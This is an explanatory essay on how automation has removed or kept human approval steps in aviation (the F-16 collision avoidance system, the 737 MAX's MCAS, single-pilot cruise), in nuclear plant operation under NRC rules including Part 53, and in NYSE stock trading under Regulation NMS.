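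The strongest evidence for removing a pilot from the decision comes from the F-16 fighter, which the US Air Force began fitting with automatic ground collision avoidance in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It waits until almost the last moment when recovery is possible, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits because a pilot flying low on purpose would switch off a system that kept interfering. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and his F-16 dived towards the ground. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive while his instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover.

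By the early 2020s Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots and nearly as many jets. The company has an interest in a high count, but these saves are easier to verify than most claims about avoided accidents because flight recorders show where an aircraft was heading when the system took over.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also acted without the crew's approval, but its pilots had good reason to want to approve its actions. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with more economical engines. American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, announced a large Airbus order the following July. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it chose instead to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

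The new engines were larger, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose was high, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the control column feel too light in certain manoeuvres to satisfy the certification rules. MCAS was meant to correct the feel by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that sets the aircraft's nose-up or nose-down balance. It worked as follows:

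1. A vane on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
2. If that angle was too high, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand, MCAS turned the stabiliser to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds.
3. A pilot could stop and reverse this with a thumb switch on the control column.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS began again if the vane still showed a high angle.
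5. Two cut-out switches disabled the stabiliser's motor altogether. The crew then had to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which became very hard at high speed.

The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. An early version also needed a high g-force reading before it would act, and could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees. Boeing dropped the g-force condition and enlarged the movement when it extended MCAS to low speeds. When the automatic system on older 737s pushed the nose down, a pilot could stop it by pulling back on the column, which is the natural reaction. Boeing disabled that cut-out for MCAS. Pilots still had two other ways to override the system, but they had to know about them.

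Most pilots did not know that the cut-out switches could stop MCAS, because Boeing had obtained the FAA's agreement to leave the system out of their manual. On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated vane set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta. The crew countered it more than twenty times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The same aircraft had the same fault the day before but landed safely, reportedly because an off-duty pilot in the spare seat suggested using the switches. On 10 March 2019, a vane failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Boeing had issued instructions by then, and the crew used the switches. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand, so they switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

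Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would almost always recognise an unwanted activation and begin to counter it within about four seconds. The use of a single sensor depended on this assumption. Certification rules forbid a design in which one failure can be catastrophic, but Boeing could place the failure in a milder category if pilots could be relied on to correct it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, published in September 2020 by the Democratic majority staff of the US House transportation committee, found that Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had called the result catastrophic.

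The House investigators traced the silence about MCAS to the cost of training. Airlines wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX after a short computer course, with no simulator time. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS as part of an existing function, because presenting it as new could mean more training and more scrutiny from the regulator. This is the most direct link in this section between competition and a lost human check, because the evidence includes a named rival, a priced contract and a record of employees weighing the consequences.

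Approval was also needed on the ground, because no airline may fly a new type until the FAA certifies the design. The FAA has long delegated much of this work to the manufacturer's employees, so people paid by Boeing examine parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf. The House investigators described cases in which such employees knew of problems that never reached the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. FAA specialists who assessed pilot training did not know how much more powerful MCAS had become. The FAA still gave its approval, but the people who gave it lacked the facts they needed, so the approval was close to nominal.

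Boeing responded to the House findings by acknowledging mistakes and hard lessons, and pointed to changes in its organisation and the intense scrutiny of the revised aircraft. The FAA promised to work with the committee and listed reforms it had begun. Both had maintained that the original certification complied with the rules, which the House investigators took as proof that the rules were inadequate. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary had judged the delegation system sound and the process properly followed. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, had told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the delegated work itself would take the agency roughly 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. That is a serious objection to abolishing delegation, but not to making sure that problems are reported. Indonesian investigators also listed faulty maintenance and crew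 performance among the causes of the Lion Air crash.

Boeing's decision was partly a calculation like the broker's. The company weighed the cost of training with some care, but if it had weighed the risk of a crash as carefully, it probably would not have taken that risk. By January 2020 it put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. Boeing underestimated how likely the harm was, even though it bore a large share of that harm itself. In that respect the case is closer to Vaughan's account of Challenger than to the broker's calculation.

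The repaired aircraft returned to US service at the end of 2020. MCAS still acts without the crew's approval, but it now compares both vanes and stays off if they disagree, acts only once for each high reading, and can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls on the column. Pilots train for it in a simulator.

### One pilot in the cruise

Long flights carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting while two stay at the controls. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots would fly the take-off and landing together and take turns flying alone during the cruise. According to Forbes BiH, the push began in 2017, when Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to look at flying with fewer pilots. Airbus also worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, which aimed to have a single pilot in the cockpit for most of a long-haul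 flight by 2025. Lufthansa took part in trials but had no plans to adopt the practice.

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, and of every other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, which opened work on new rules, required that flying with one pilot at the controls be at least as safe as flying with two. It also required aircraft certified for the purpose, with equipment to detect a pilot who has collapsed, and a way for a lone pilot to use the toilet.

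Like the flight engineer's departure, this would remove a cross-check. One pilot can already override or overlook the other. Current rules also allow one pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, leaving only one alert pilot. Under eMCO, that period would grow to two hours or more, and the second pilot would be asleep elsewhere.

EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether the condition could be met. Their work began in late 2022 and ended with the *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). The researchers listed what a crew must deal with in the cruise, from a routine radio call to a fire, and compared how two pilots and one would manage each. They drew on a survey of pilots, interviews with industry and two experiments in full simulators. In an A320 simulator, they studied fatigue, boredom and sleep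 inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. In an A350 simulator, they put lone pilots through normal flight and various failures. Each period alone lasted 150 minutes, including the time the second pilot needed to wake up and be briefed.

The lone pilots were bored and tired in normal flight, but rarely overworked. In 80 per cent of the crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the period, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. Pilots in two-pilot crews doze too. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* reports on a 2026 survey of 7,200 pilots for their union federation, in which 76.8 per cent said they had had at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. Pilots worried about fatigue may have been more likely to answer, and the federation opposes reduced crews. Still, the figure suggests that present rest arrangements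 are poor, which is an argument for letting pilots sleep properly in a bunk. It also suggests that a lone pilot might often doze with nobody there to notice.

The value of the second pilot was clearest in a medical emergency. One lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the mistake was not corrected until the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. One error is little evidence of how often such mistakes happen, but almost all participants in that experiment worried about the missing cross-check. Rutten and colleagues think software could check some predictable tasks, but they found no technical or procedural substitute for the other checks. A pilot who checks her own work may repeat the reasoning that caused the error.

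Waking the other pilot is a slow remedy. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, and a groggy pilot should neither fly nor take part in decisions. Most participants found it hard to follow a fixed waiting period, particularly when the sleeper was the captain, and few captains would wait half an hour during an emergency. In the A320 experiment, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did normally. But the experiment had few participants, and the resting pilot had already been awake in the cockpit for a couple of minutes when the fire broke out. If cabin pressure fails suddenly at 35,000 feet, people have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time.

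The hardest requirement is detecting that a pilot has fallen ill. In a 1971 simulation study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice a subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues treat that as the standard for a machine, and no machine yet meets it. Cameras can track eyelids, but a colleague also notices sweating, a change of skin colour or an odd answer to a question. A device that monitors the controls for strange inputs is of little use during cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch them for a long time. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every fifteen minutes, but cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

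How much this matters depends on how often pilots fall ill, and the data are poor. In their companion report, Rutten and colleagues cite US accident records for the 1980s. Pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely each time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in aircraft with one pilot. This contrast exaggerates the risk of eMCO, where a second pilot is on board and the autopilot is flying. Fatigue and milder impairment are far more common. Pilots who answered the project's survey reported noticing a subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every thousand flight hours, which excludes the cases nobody noticed.

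Simons, Maher and colleagues, who are specialists in aviation medicine, also regard the second pilot as a main safeguard against such risks (*Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, 2025).

The researchers concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots, which is a weaker claim than that eMCO is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given them details of the new cockpit systems, so they could not assess how well those systems would make up for the missing pilot. Supporters can fairly reply that the researchers judged a future operation by current cockpits. But EASA's condition puts the burden of proof on those who want the change, and they cannot meet it by withholding the evidence.

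It is also unclear whether the proposal would save airlines money. The world federations of airline pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) put a paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, before ICAO in August 2025. It describes the idea as an attempt to get more hours out of pilots and cut labour costs, but denies that it would save money. The federations' members have jobs at stake, as the American union's did in 1981, but Rutten and colleagues partly agree with them about the savings. They expected new costs for equipment and training, and no financial benefit unless regulators relaxed the rules a second time to let crews work longer shifts, which they saw no sign of.

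*Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Rouwhorst and Ferraiuolo, 2025) records growing criticism from professional associations and unions. EASA, the regulator, asked the project to stop updating its own website and decided that the researchers should not appear at public events.

EASA had already begun to slow down before the study ended. In January 2025, it moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the results came out in June, it paused the work. Before restarting, the agency wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that eases the workload, monitors the pilots' alertness and guards against security threats, and to prove its benefits first on flights with two pilots (Gilbert, *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*). Airlines would therefore have to pay for the smart cockpit,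 and regulators would see it work, before anyone removed the second pilot. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects that without regulatory support Airbus's more advanced automation projects may stay at the research stage for some years.

The two-pilot rule still stands in the autumn of 2026, but Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is moving towards specific requirements for cockpit AI systems, and that developers demonstrated some of these systems in Cologne in September. A system that advises two pilots does not require a change to the rule.

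That rule binds every airline in Europe, so none can gain by going first, whereas either of the two brokers could. Manufacturers have instead had to argue their case in public before a regulator.

The United States has meanwhile tightened the rules for some small jets. In September 2026 the FAA announced an end to exemptions that had for years let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*. From 18 years of accidents, the FAA estimated that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents about twice as often as similar Citations certified for a single pilot. Because both groups flew with one pilot, the comparison suggests that flying alone is riskier in a cockpit laid out for two, but it does not measure how much a second pilot improves safety. The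 FAA also found that compliance with many of the exemptions' conditions had deteriorated, with incomplete records, training on unapproved devices and some falsified checks. Thirteen of the 14 organisations that held one type of exemption had already lost it or failed to get it extended.

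## Why do nuclear plants still need an operator's consent?

A nuclear reactor can shut itself down automatically, but in a conventional American plant only a licensed operator can decide to raise its power. This is because an unwanted rise in power can damage the fuel, while an unnecessary shutdown loses the owner some electricity sales. Waiting for approval is also usually safe, because the reactor stays at its current power until the operator agrees to a change.

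### What the machines do alone

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, several independent sets of instruments, typically four, measure quantities such as neutron levels, pressure, temperature and coolant flow. If readings from two of the four sets cross a limit, the protection system automatically cuts the current to the magnets that hold the control rods above the core. The rods fall in within a few seconds, absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. Operators can also shut the reactor down by hand at any time.

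After the chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel still gives off heat, at first 6 or 7 per cent of full power, or about 200 megawatts in a large reactor. That is enough to melt the fuel if it loses its cooling water, so emergency pumps also start automatically when pressure falls too far. The engineering standards behind US rules require a protective action to run to completion once it has begun, and operators must then act deliberately to return the system to normal. This makes it hard to stop an emergency system by accident, but operators who misjudge the situation can still stop one deliberately.

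Designers also limit how much they rely on people early in an accident. Under the thirty-minute principle, which Germany and several other European countries apply, a designer must show that the plant can cope with the accidents in its safety analysis for half an hour without help from operators. The American industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets minimum times that must pass before designers can count on operators in a safety analysis. These times are longer for rarer and more severe accidents, and increase with each control the operators must work. By contrast, Boeing allowed pilots about four seconds to respond in its analysis of MCAS.

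Both standards govern what a designer may assume. They do not stop an operator from intervening in the first minute.

### What needs a person's agreement

US regulations allow only operators licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to use a reactor's controls, meaning equipment that directly affects its power or its reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or shrink). Other equipment can affect power indirectly. For example, if a worker in the turbine hall shuts off a heater that warms the water returning to the reactor, the colder water can strengthen the chain reaction. Under 10 CFR 50.54(j), anyone who operates such equipment needs the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator who is present at the controls.

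This is an approval step in the strict sense, although the operator often approves a colleague's action rather than a machine's. The word "knowledge" means the consent must be informed, as Billings wanted for pilots.

The same regulation sets minimum crew sizes so that someone is there to give consent. Senior operators, who hold a higher licence, may direct the work of others.

| Reactors running at the site | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators |
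|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | One | 2 | 2 |
| Two of two | One | 2 | 3 |
| Two of two | Two | 3 | 4 |
| Three of three | Three | 4 | 6 |

A senior operator must be in the control room whenever a reactor is running, and each fuelled reactor needs another licensed person at its controls. Like Europe's two-pilot rule, these minimums apply to every competitor, so no plant owner can gain by cutting its crew first.

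A senior operator must also approve any emergency departure from a plant's licence before it happens. The plant may depart from its licence if the public needs protection at once and staff can see no permitted action that would protect it adequately. Designers and regulators cannot write a procedure for every accident, so people at the plant must be able to break one, with the agreement of someone trained to judge the decision.

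### Three Mile Island

The worst accident at an American commercial reactor happened because operators overrode a machine that was working correctly. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania. Rising pressure opened a relief valve, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should have closed again almost immediately, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the electrical signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

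After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure. They had learned in training never to let that tank fill up, because they could then lose control of the pressure. They had no instrument that showed the level in the reactor itself, where water was turning to steam. Within five minutes of the start of the accident, they had stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to a trickle, and about half the core eventually melted.

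The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been a minor incident if the emergency pumps had kept running. The commission also criticised the operators' training and procedures, the control room and the regulator, and did not put the blame mainly on the operators. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The fuel survived because that reactor was running at low power and the crew found the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to warn its customers, but the warning did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island.

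The accident supports the thirty-minute principle, because the crew made the harmful decision when they had had the least time to work out what was wrong. It does not support removing people altogether, because a person stopped the leak and no automatic system at the plant would have done so. More than two hours into the accident, a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suspected the relief valve and had a second valve behind it closed. It helped that he did not share the first crew's assumptions.

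Commercial rivalry played no part in the decision to cut the water, and the plant's owner was a regulated utility with its own service area. The accident still hurt the owner badly. Little radiation escaped, but the clean-up took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The accident also hurt other utilities, and before the end of 1979 they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. In terms of the earlier model, each utility had learned that it shared the losses from a competitor's mistake, and unlike the brokers, they could see what the others were doing.

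### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse also had the clearest American case of production pressure at a reactor. The pressure delayed a human inspection, and the decision to keep the reactor running should have depended on that inspection. No automated action was involved.

In 2001 the NRC learned that metal tubes through the lids of some reactors were cracking. It wanted owners of the most susceptible plants to inspect the tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it shut the reactor for refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. When workers inspected the lid, they found that acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressure of the cooling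 system.

There had been warning signs for years. Workers had left deposits of boric acid on the lid during earlier shutdowns, and rust had repeatedly clogged the filters of air monitors in the building. Managers had also put off cutting larger openings that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. In its own analysis, FirstEnergy blamed a focus on production and a habit of doing the minimum the rules required. Much of this looks like Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, but some of it was worse. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections.

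The pressure also affected the regulator. In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant keep running largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Richard Meserve, then the agency's chairman, rejected that finding and defended the staff's judgement that the risk was acceptable. The staff did not know about the hole, and a few weeks' delay can look reasonable if the only danger is a slow crack. But the inspection was supposed to show whether there was anything worse. The delay was a bad deal for FirstEnergy too, because the plant stayed closed for two years at a cost of about $600 million.

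One such case is not enough to establish how common this pressure is. A later section considers whether opening electricity markets to competition made reactors less safe.

### Twelve reactors in one control room

The first serious challenge to the staffing rule was NuScale Power's design for a plant in which one crew runs up to twelve small reactors. The NRC's staffing table stops at three reactors and has no entry for three reactors in one control room. A separate rule requires a licensed person at each reactor's controls, which would have meant twelve people at the controls, plus a senior operator.

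During its review of NuScale's design, the NRC accepted a crew of six licensed operators for all twelve reactors, and in 2021 it accepted a crew of three. It also let NuScale drop the shift technical adviser, an engineer the NRC had added to control-room crews after Three Mile Island. NuScale based its case on a design that cools the reactors by natural circulation after an accident, without pumps or operator action, and on simulator trials in which crews dealt with faults in several reactors. The approvals apply to that design and its control room, so a company with a different reactor could not simply adopt the same crew size.

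Three people may be enough for twelve reactors that fail one at a time. An earthquake or a loss of the electricity grid would affect all twelve at once, so the simulator trials had to include simultaneous faults to be a useful test. Even if a plant needs no operator action to stay safe, an operator's mistake can still cause harm. In 2020 the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised a problem with boron, which is dissolved in the cooling water to absorb neutrons. After some accidents, water with little boron could collect near the core, and operators who restored the flow carelessly could push it in and restart the chain reaction. The committee did not oppose certification of the design.

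### Part 53

The NRC has since written a set of rules that any developer can use. Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026 according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*, is optional, and developers can still apply under the older rules. It divides new plants into two classes. An "interaction-dependent" plant relies on people for some part of its response to accidents. A "self-reliant" plant does not, and to qualify it must pass five tests, which appear in the eCFR:

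1. It meets the safety limits without counting on human action to control an accident.
2. Its risk assessment gives the same result.
3. None of its safety functions depends on an action that the analysis assigns to a person.
4. Credible human errors cannot disable its safety features, and equipment failures do not leave a person to work them by hand.
5. No important human action is needed as an extra layer of defence.

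The fourth test addresses the problem at Three Mile Island, where the emergency pumps worked until someone turned them down. A plant would fail the test if it needed pumps that an operator could wrongly stop. Part 53 also requires every new plant to show operators directly whether important relief valves are open or closed, which the light at Three Mile Island did not do.

A plant that qualifies as self-reliant has less demanding requirements for its operators. Traditional operators must each apply for a licence, pass an examination that the NRC has reviewed, and renew the licence every six years. At a self-reliant plant, anyone whose job may involve moving the controls automatically receives a general licence. The NRC approves the plant's training and examination programmes instead of each candidate, but it receives a list of names every year and can suspend an individual. In its replies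 to public comments on the rule, the NRC (2026) treats operators with a general licence as equivalent to senior operators, because both may direct other people's work.

Part 53 also replaces the fixed staffing table with a plan that the developer proposes and the NRC approves. A self-reliant plant's plan must ensure that somebody monitors the fuelled reactors continuously and that responsibility for them never lapses. Each plan must also explain how the crew can reach someone with engineering expertise in a situation that its procedures and training don't cover.

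Operators need not be at the plant, but wherever they work, they must be able to shut the reactor down immediately. Operators of self-reliant plants must also receive the plant's operating data and be able to send out staff promptly. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to provide for controlling several remote plants from one centre. The NRC replied that nothing prevents an operator from holding a licence at more than one plant run by the same employer, and the final text limits a licence to "the facility or facilities" for which the NRC issues it. This removes one obstacle to controlling many sites from one centre, but each plant's staffing plan would still need approval.

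### From consent to monitoring

The most important change in Part 53 for approval steps is that it drops the requirement for an operator's knowledge and consent, although the new classes of plant are more prominent. Staff may work equipment that indirectly affects the reactor's power without an operator agreeing to the action or knowing about it in advance, as long as an operator is monitoring the plant's condition. The rule itself replaces the approval step with general supervision in both classes of plant, including the one that relies on people for safety.

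Part 53 goes further for load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, such as a request from the electricity grid. The older rules do not allow this, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a review of the new rule by the law firm K&L Gates. Under the older rules, the grid can request a change in power, but an operator has to make it. Under Part 53 the plant can respond by itself, provided that an operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with tighter limits than those in the safety analysis can immediately block any demand that would threaten safe operation or that the equipment cannot meet. Any one of the three is enough, so a developer can leave this check entirely to software. The usual requirement that an operator monitor automatic power changes does not apply during load following, although the staffing plan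 may still put somebody on watch.

| Decision | Conventional plant | Plant under Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown | Machine or operator | Machine or operator, who may be elsewhere |
| Working other equipment that affects power | Operator must know and consent | Operator must be monitoring the plant |
| Following outside demand automatically | Not allowed | Allowed if a machine or a person can refuse |
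| Crew size | Fixed table | Plan that the NRC approves |
| Departing from the licence in an emergency | Senior operator approves first | Senior or generally licensed operator approves first |

Automatic load following moves a plant roughly from level 5 to level 7 or beyond on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. There is a fair case for it, since demand changes many times a day, most adjustments are small, and an operator who approved each one would soon stop examining them. French reactors have followed automatic signals from the grid for decades, within a set range and with operators in the control room. This is good evidence that reactors can follow load automatically, but not that they can do so with nobody nearby.

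The last row of the table has barely changed. Even when a plant's designers have proved to the NRC's satisfaction that it needs no human help, a qualified person must approve any departure from its licence in an emergency before it happens. This approval step is for situations the analysis doesn't cover, so improving the analysis cannot make it redundant.

### Reasons and objections

The NRC argues that crew size should suit a reactor's design and the work the crew has to do, which a table written for large water-cooled reactors cannot ensure. Developers also have a financial reason to want flexible crews. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, an analysis by lawyers who advise the industry, expects smaller crews to cut operating costs meaningfully for some designs, especially small reactors in remote places. As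 reactors get smaller, crew costs fall more slowly than output, so a reactor with a hundredth of a large plant's output could hardly pay for a tenth of its staff. The fixed table would keep some small reactors out of the market by making them too expensive to run.

One objection in the public comments was that the requirements on staffing and human factors set no clear standard for passing. The NRC answered that it could not write specific criteria for every kind of reactor and pointed to separate guidance for its reviewers. This is reasonable, but it replaces a number that anyone can check with the judgement of the agency's staff, who may face pressure over individual plants, as they did at Davis-Besse.

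Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has argued for years that developers overstate the benefits of passive safety and that regulators should not relax other protections because of it. His objection is serious for self-reliant plants, because the evidence for their safety comes mostly from calculations and tests done before the plant runs. If the analysis missed a way for the plant to fail, it was also used to justify removing the people who might have dealt with that failure. Supporters can reply that the five tests are hard to pass, that small reactors contain less radioactive material, and that Three Mile Island showed the risk of relying on operators. These replies are strongest for very small reactors, but Part 53 has no size limit.

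Bainbridge's irony also applies to self-reliant plants. An operator who monitors one may go years without making an important decision, but must approve an emergency departure from its licence. Part 53 requires a programme to keep such operators proficient, and its success will depend largely on how realistic the practice is.

### Pressure on the regulator

At Davis-Besse, a company wanted to keep one reactor running. Political pressure on the NRC, by contrast, can change the rules for every plant at once, and no plant inspection will reveal the pressure.

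In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations (quoted in K&L Gates) and set deadlines for licensing decisions. The order also cut back the advisory committee that had raised the boron problem, keeping only the minimum its legal duties require and limiting its reviews to new or noteworthy issues. The following month Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. The NRC (2026) announced Part 53 under the heading of the executive order and promised faster, simpler and cheaper licensing that would still give priority to safety.

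Work on Part 53 began before the order. Congress called for such a rule in 2019 and gave the NRC until the end of 2027, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The NRC published its proposal in October 2024, seven months before the order. The proposal already included generally licensed operators, since the public comments discuss them. The order's influence is easier to see where the final text differs from the proposal. K&L Gates notes, for example, that the final rule dropped a requirement to keep radiation doses to the public as low as reasonably achievable, a principle the order had told the NRC to reconsider. The NRC said that a reference to its general radiation standards was sufficient.

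There is stronger evidence that political pressure influenced the speed of the reform and radiation protection than that it removed the consent requirement. Commercial pressure may partly explain why the requirement was removed, because developers wanted cheaper crews and took part in the consultation. But they made their case in public, as aircraft manufacturers had to, and the NRC published its reasons for accepting or refusing each request.

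### Microreactors, and what plants have used so far

The next proposal would reduce the operator's part further. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, known as Part 57 and published on 1 May 2026, covers very small reactors and others with similarly low risk. It would permit remote and autonomous operation, with staffing and qualification requirements that reflect a smaller role for operators. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee several reactors. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called the reactors "inherently safe, but not inherently ignored". Many of the designs rely on gravity and the natural movement of fluids for cooling, so reviewers could concentrate on the worst accident imaginable instead of a long list of accidents.

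Even supporters see the operating arrangements as unsettled. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues that rules written for large plants can add cost and delay to small ones without making them correspondingly safer, but it warns that the new rule's success will depend partly on its assumptions about remote and autonomous operation. The NRC asked for public comments on both subjects by 15 June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. Executive Order 14300 gives the agency until November 2026 to finish its new rules.

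No plant has yet operated under any of these relaxations. NuScale has approval for its three-person crew but no running plant. Its first American project, for a group of utilities in Utah and neighbouring states, ended in 2023 when too few of them signed up for the power. Several developers had expressed interest in Part 53 before it took effect, according to Energy Central's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, but they must first obtain a licence and build a reactor. The large reactors that now supply American electricity run under the older rules, with a licensed operator at the controls whose consent colleagues still need.

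## How did stock trading lose its human approval steps?

Aircraft makers and nuclear developers had to persuade a regulator before they could remove a human approval step. In American stock trading, a regulator's rule gave exchanges a reason to remove it, because from 2005 traders could ignore the prices of any exchange that kept one. Competition also gave exchanges a reason, since electronic rivals were already taking business from the slow ones.

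### An order on the exchange floor

Suppose that in 2002 an investor told her broker to buy 2,000 IBM shares at the market price. The broker's computer sent the order to the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), where it appeared on the screen of the specialist, the trader responsible for IBM stock. He looked for a seller among the orders on his screen and the brokers standing at his post, or sold her his own shares. The exchange's computers could deliver the order, but usually only the specialist could complete it, which made his action an approval step.

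A specialist could notice an absurd price, slow trading when everyone wanted to sell, and sometimes get the customer a better price than the one displayed. But he also traded for his own firm, and the delay gave him time to see whether he could profit at the customer's expense. In 2004, five specialist firms agreed to pay more than $240 million to settle charges that they had put their own trades ahead of customers' orders.

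The New York Stock Exchange automated the specialist's tasks in stages. In 2000 it began letting brokers request automatic execution for small orders, and in early 2003 it began using software to publish quotes. At the end of 2006 it introduced the Hybrid Market, which made automatic execution the default.

| | Around 2002 | After Hybrid, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to buy | The investor | The investor |
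| Who publishes the exchange's price | The specialist, by hand | Software |
| Who completes an ordinary order | Usually the specialist | Software |
| Time to execute a market order | About ten seconds | Less than one second |
| Who handles a very large order | Usually a floor broker, using his own judgement | Often an algorithm that splits it into small orders |
| What happens if the price jumps | The specialist can slow trading | Automatic execution stops and an auction takes over |

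### A rule against waiting

Before 2005, a rule protected the NYSE floor from electronic markets. If an exchange displayed the best price for an NYSE-listed stock, other markets were not supposed to trade at a worse one, even if a person had to act before anyone could get the better price. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later explained in *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016) that an electronic market often responded in one second and a manual one in fifteen, so a buyer who waited for the floor could miss both its price and the slightly worse price available elsewhere.

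The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005) kept the ban on trading at prices worse than those displayed on other markets, but only for displayed prices that traders could reach immediately and automatically. A price does not qualify if "any human intervention after the time an order is received" can determine what happens to the order.

Suppose the NYSE displays an offer to sell at $20.00 and an electronic market displays one at $20.02. If software will execute the NYSE offer immediately, other markets cannot sell to the buyer at $20.02 while that offer is available, but they can ignore the offer if a specialist must act first. This rule lets an exchange keep its specialists, but the exchange may then lose a trade even when it displays the best price in the country.

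The SEC said it wanted to get investors better prices. Its staff had estimated that one trade in forty took place at a worse price than the best one displayed. The commissioners split over the rule, which the two Republicans called anti-competitive, according to Investment Executive's *Regulation NMS is accepted by the SEC*. The same report says people cited the decision as one reason for the NYSE's bid for Archipelago, an electronic rival.

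The NYSE had been planning Hybrid since 2004, when the rule was still a proposal, so the rule's effect is hard to separate from that of the exchange's electronic competitors. Automation did not preserve the NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks, which fell from about 79 per cent in January 2005 to about 25 per cent in October 2009. Once several exchanges could execute an order immediately, customers had less reason to prefer the NYSE.

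In 2005 the SEC also ruled out any deliberate delay in an automated market. It relaxed this rule in 2016, when it approved IEX, an exchange that holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. One trading firm objected that a millisecond is negligible only to a human trader. IEX's delay is about a third of a millisecond, too short for a person to approve anything. The definitions of automated and manual quotations were still in the regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile.

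### What happened when the specialist stepped back

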